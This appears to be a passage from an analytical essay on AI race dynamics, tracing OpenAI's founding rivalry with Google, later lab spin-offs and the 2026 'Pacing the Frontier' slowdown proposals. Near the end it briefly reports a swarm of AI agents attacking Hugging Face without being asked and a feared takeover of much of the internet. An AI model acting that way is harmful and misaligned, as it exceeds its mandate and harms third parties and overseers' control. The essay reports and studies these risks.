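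In his letter of 12 July, Sutskever compared OpenAI's 600 graphics processors with Google Brain's estimated 100,000 and listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI. It had to produce the best AI results every year, get 5,000 processors as soon as possible, hire more people, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He did not list safety research. He estimated that the processors would cost at most $12 million to buy, plus $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware.

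Some of this expense had nothing to do with Google, because any lab that wanted to build AGI would have needed faster computers. Sutskever compared AI to particle physics, where even clever physicists can't learn how the universe works with a machine that is too small. But only a lab with rivals needs the best results every year or an overwhelming advantage. Even 5,000 processors would have been a twentieth of what he thought Google Brain had.

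Musk was alarmed again on 31 January 2018, when Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, sent him a chart counting papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, while the top American universities had 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that, without immediate and dramatic action, everyone except Google would become irrelevant. He saw two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and thought they might need both.

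Brockman answered that evening that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, so the chart was a poor guide to its progress. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course. He wanted custom hardware, a massive data centre and about 900 employees by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. But he warned that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". He called this a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who preferred a communist victory to nuclear war.

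In the model, "better red than dead" means an enmity below 1, but this lowers the risk much only if enmity is well below 1. With a lead of 0.3, reducing the follower's enmity from 1 to 0.9 lowers the chance of disaster only from 70% to 67%. Brockman's position was sincere enough that OpenAI soon promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI. But the same Charter said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to do any good, so it would race until a rival got that close.

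Karpathy sent Musk a longer analysis an hour after Brockman's email. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and might since have doubled. Google's parent company, which earned about $20 billion a year, could still easily afford that. Karpathy thought OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete on its existing funding. He wrote that it might be "making things worse" if it kept publishing its research without being able to compete, because Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers.

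Karpathy did not much like the idea of turning OpenAI into an ordinary company either. He thought that building a product would distract researchers and that investors might push them in the wrong direction. The most promising option, in his view, was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and fund the research with sales of self-driving cars. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman early the next morning, adding that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. Musk and Karpathy both worked for Tesla, so the conclusion suited them, but Karpathy's worries about products and investors look fairly prescient.

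OpenAI's leaders turned down Tesla and turned to Microsoft instead. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft". OpenAI had been running experiments on Google's machines, even though it existed to keep AGI out of Google's hands. Nine days later Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

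Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The month before, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. The email was later released in the American government's antitrust case against Google. Scott's fear of losing a market and the OpenAI founders' fear of a dictator led to the same purchase of computers.

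### Google's reply to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public, partly because such models make things up and can be offensive. Within weeks *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, partly because of an error in an advertisement for Bard. In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind under Demis Hassabis.

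The *Times* also reported in early 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. This is close to the model's prediction that when a follower catches up, the leader will take fewer precautions so that it can keep its place. Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop Google from dominating AI, but their success made Google move faster, gave it a stronger reason to release the systems it had already built, and led it to put all its main AI researchers under Demis Hassabis, whom Musk had feared most. The danger in 2023 was mostly embarrassment and misinformation, so the episode does not show that Google would cut corners with something that could kill people.

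### Labs founded against other labs

Armstrong and colleagues wanted teams to merge, but OpenAI's people kept leaving to start new ones.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. In The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk says they left because they no longer trusted Altman's leadership. But CafeF's *Elon Musk muốn kiềm chế quyền lực AI của Google*, a Vietnamese report on the same interview, notes that earlier accounts also mentioned disagreements about safety, governance and OpenAI's commercial partners.

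Dario Amodei's account puts less weight on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it. He argues that a careful company could develop better safety methods, publish them, and show that caution is compatible with commercial success. Others would then copy it, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

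He describes one way it works. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits to "a real tension". Anthropic's example has more force if the company leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". By its own account, Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn anyway, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public release of such a model by a few months at most, and Anthropic missed the chance to be first. In a 2023 pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic used the argument for a lasting lead to raise money to compete. It predicted that the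 companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and so induces others to do both. He believes that safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate, and that the acceleration therefore does more harm than the example does good. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but says that the example is less powerful.

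Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar complaint when he resigned in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he thought the company was trying its best.

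Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the month he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Critics suspected that he wanted time to catch up. In April he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would create "a third option" beside Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership. He argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. In 2025 researchers at two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without the kind of safety report that other leading labs publish, a claim anyone could check.

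Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, seven months after the failed attempt to remove Altman. He said the company would have one product and would escape the "competitive rat race" by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. But its founders also said they planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. A lab that sells nothing has no customers to please, but it still has investors and can still follow its rivals' progress. It also gives outsiders little to examine, so they mostly have to take its word that safety is ahead.

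Each of these departures moved experienced people from an established lab to a new competitor. In the model, that reduces the lead and adds a team, both of which raise the risk. The founders could answer that in the model the leading team always judges the danger correctly, while a real one that underestimates it may waste even a long lead. If Amodei and his colleagues were right about OpenAI's management, staying would have strengthened a lab that was not going to be careful enough. But anyone who trusts himself more than his employer can make this argument, and Musk, Amodei and Sutskever all made some version of it.

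### Musk's verdict on his own plan

In July 2026 Musk discussed OpenAI's founding with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*. According to The News International, he said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. Then Anthropic split from OpenAI and became the leader, and the knock-on effects sped up the whole field. CafeF reports that he said he had not intended this, and that every course of action seemed to lead to faster AI.

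Musk had also praised Anthropic earlier that month. Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, quotes him as saying he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and that nobody else had released a model as good as its best.

A founder's admission that his plan backfired is usually worth taking seriously, because people rarely volunteer such things. But Musk had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI two months earlier, and it suits him to blame the acceleration on OpenAI and its offshoot. In these reports he doesn't mention xAI, which he started long after he could see the effects of OpenAI, the first counterweight. If every option leads to faster AI, he and the others also bear little blame for the ones they chose.

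### Would the race have come anyway?

The founders' emails give good reason to think that OpenAI made little difference. Sutskever wrote in his July 2017 letter that neural networks, "the earliest and simplest ideas about AI", had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He expected specialised hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. Karpathy agreed that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. If hardware was the main obstacle, somebody would have overcome it once computers became cheap enough. Google's researchers also published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 without OpenAI's help.

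In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated that the cost of matching a recent model falls roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million to match after two years and $1.6 million after three. He expected many companies to be able to produce models of that quality, and he saw the Chinese lab DeepSeek as a new competitor whose costs followed the same trend. No single lab's decision in 2015 could have prevented this competition for long.

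Cheap imitation explains why others join a race better than it explains when the race starts. Someone first had to bet a great deal of money that larger models would keep improving. OpenAI did so while DeepMind was underestimating the benefits of scale and Google was slow to release what it had. Some of the fall in costs comes from research that the rivals paid for because they were racing. The fear of Google probably started the race a few years earlier and determined who took part, but AI seems unlikely to have remained a quiet Google monopoly without it. Facebook already had far more processors than OpenAI in 2017, and by 2019 Microsoft was worried.

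A race may also be better than one lab working alone. Suppose that a lone lab has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and, if it succeeds, a 20% chance of permanently abusing its power. Suppose that with five labs the chance of disaster rises to 20% because they hurry more, but the chance of abuse after success falls to 5% because they can restrain one another. The total chance of a terrible outcome is 24% in both cases, so which is safer depends on whether these figures understate the danger of abuse by a lone lab or the danger of haste. The founders made a guess about this in 2015, and there is still no good way to check it.

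Rivals could restrain one another by testing each other's models before release. Musk suggested to *The Economist* that leading labs should have a week or two to do this, because a competitor has every reason to find the faults. A competitor also has a reason to exaggerate them. Axios reports that in the same month Hassabis proposed a less partisan tester, a standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee.

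### Trying to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, people inside the labs described their situation much as Armstrong and colleagues had. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao were among those who signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" petition (Fortune, 2026). The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

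On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which turned this mood into a plan. He gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. When others called for a pause in 2023, he had thought the models were too weak to learn much from, but he now believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

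He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, which somewhat supports Amodei's theory that good practices spread. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk thought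 research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That kind of slowdown would give each lab exclusive access to its strongest systems.

American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step because it forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts may condemn a plain agreement of this kind without weighing its benefits. Labs that jointly paid for safety research but set their own timetables would face less legal risk, though this would not slow anyone down. Amodei recognised the problem and asked for government mediation or exemptions. Rules that Congress or a regulator imposed on every lab would avoid most of the antitrust risk.

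The labs would also have to believe one another. Lawfare quotes one market leader as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every lab makes that offer, none has to slow down first, so the offers will have little effect until someone can verify that labs are slowing down. Embedded evaluators could do this, but they would have to report on precautions without revealing how far ahead or behind each lab was, because in the model that knowledge can make hostile teams more reckless.

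Critics doubt that Amodei should design the system. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) judged that it was winning the race. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and asked why the industry should then police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that strict rules would protect established labs from newcomers. It also questioned the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator paid by Anthropic will do little to reassure a rival that already suspects the company. Pacing may still be a good idea, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for someone other than the labs to choose and pay the evaluators.

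In November Amodei followed his essay with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to a post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces. The delay shows that a leading lab can slow down a little on its own. But a company more than six weeks ahead can do so without losing its place, so the delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to pass it.

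Fear of China is the hardest obstacle to a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would accept a slowdown only if it did not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. In his November essay he called stopping AI development infeasible, and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Altman reasoned in much the same way about Google in his first email to Musk. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected even a pause, because China would not join it. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump also refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve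 American hegemony.

Amodei wants to keep chip controls while negotiating, so that the United States has a long enough lead to be careful. In the model, a larger lead does help. But China is the follower, so Beijing's enmity matters most, and controls meant to hold China back are likely to increase that enmity. If the controls raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise Beijing's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%.
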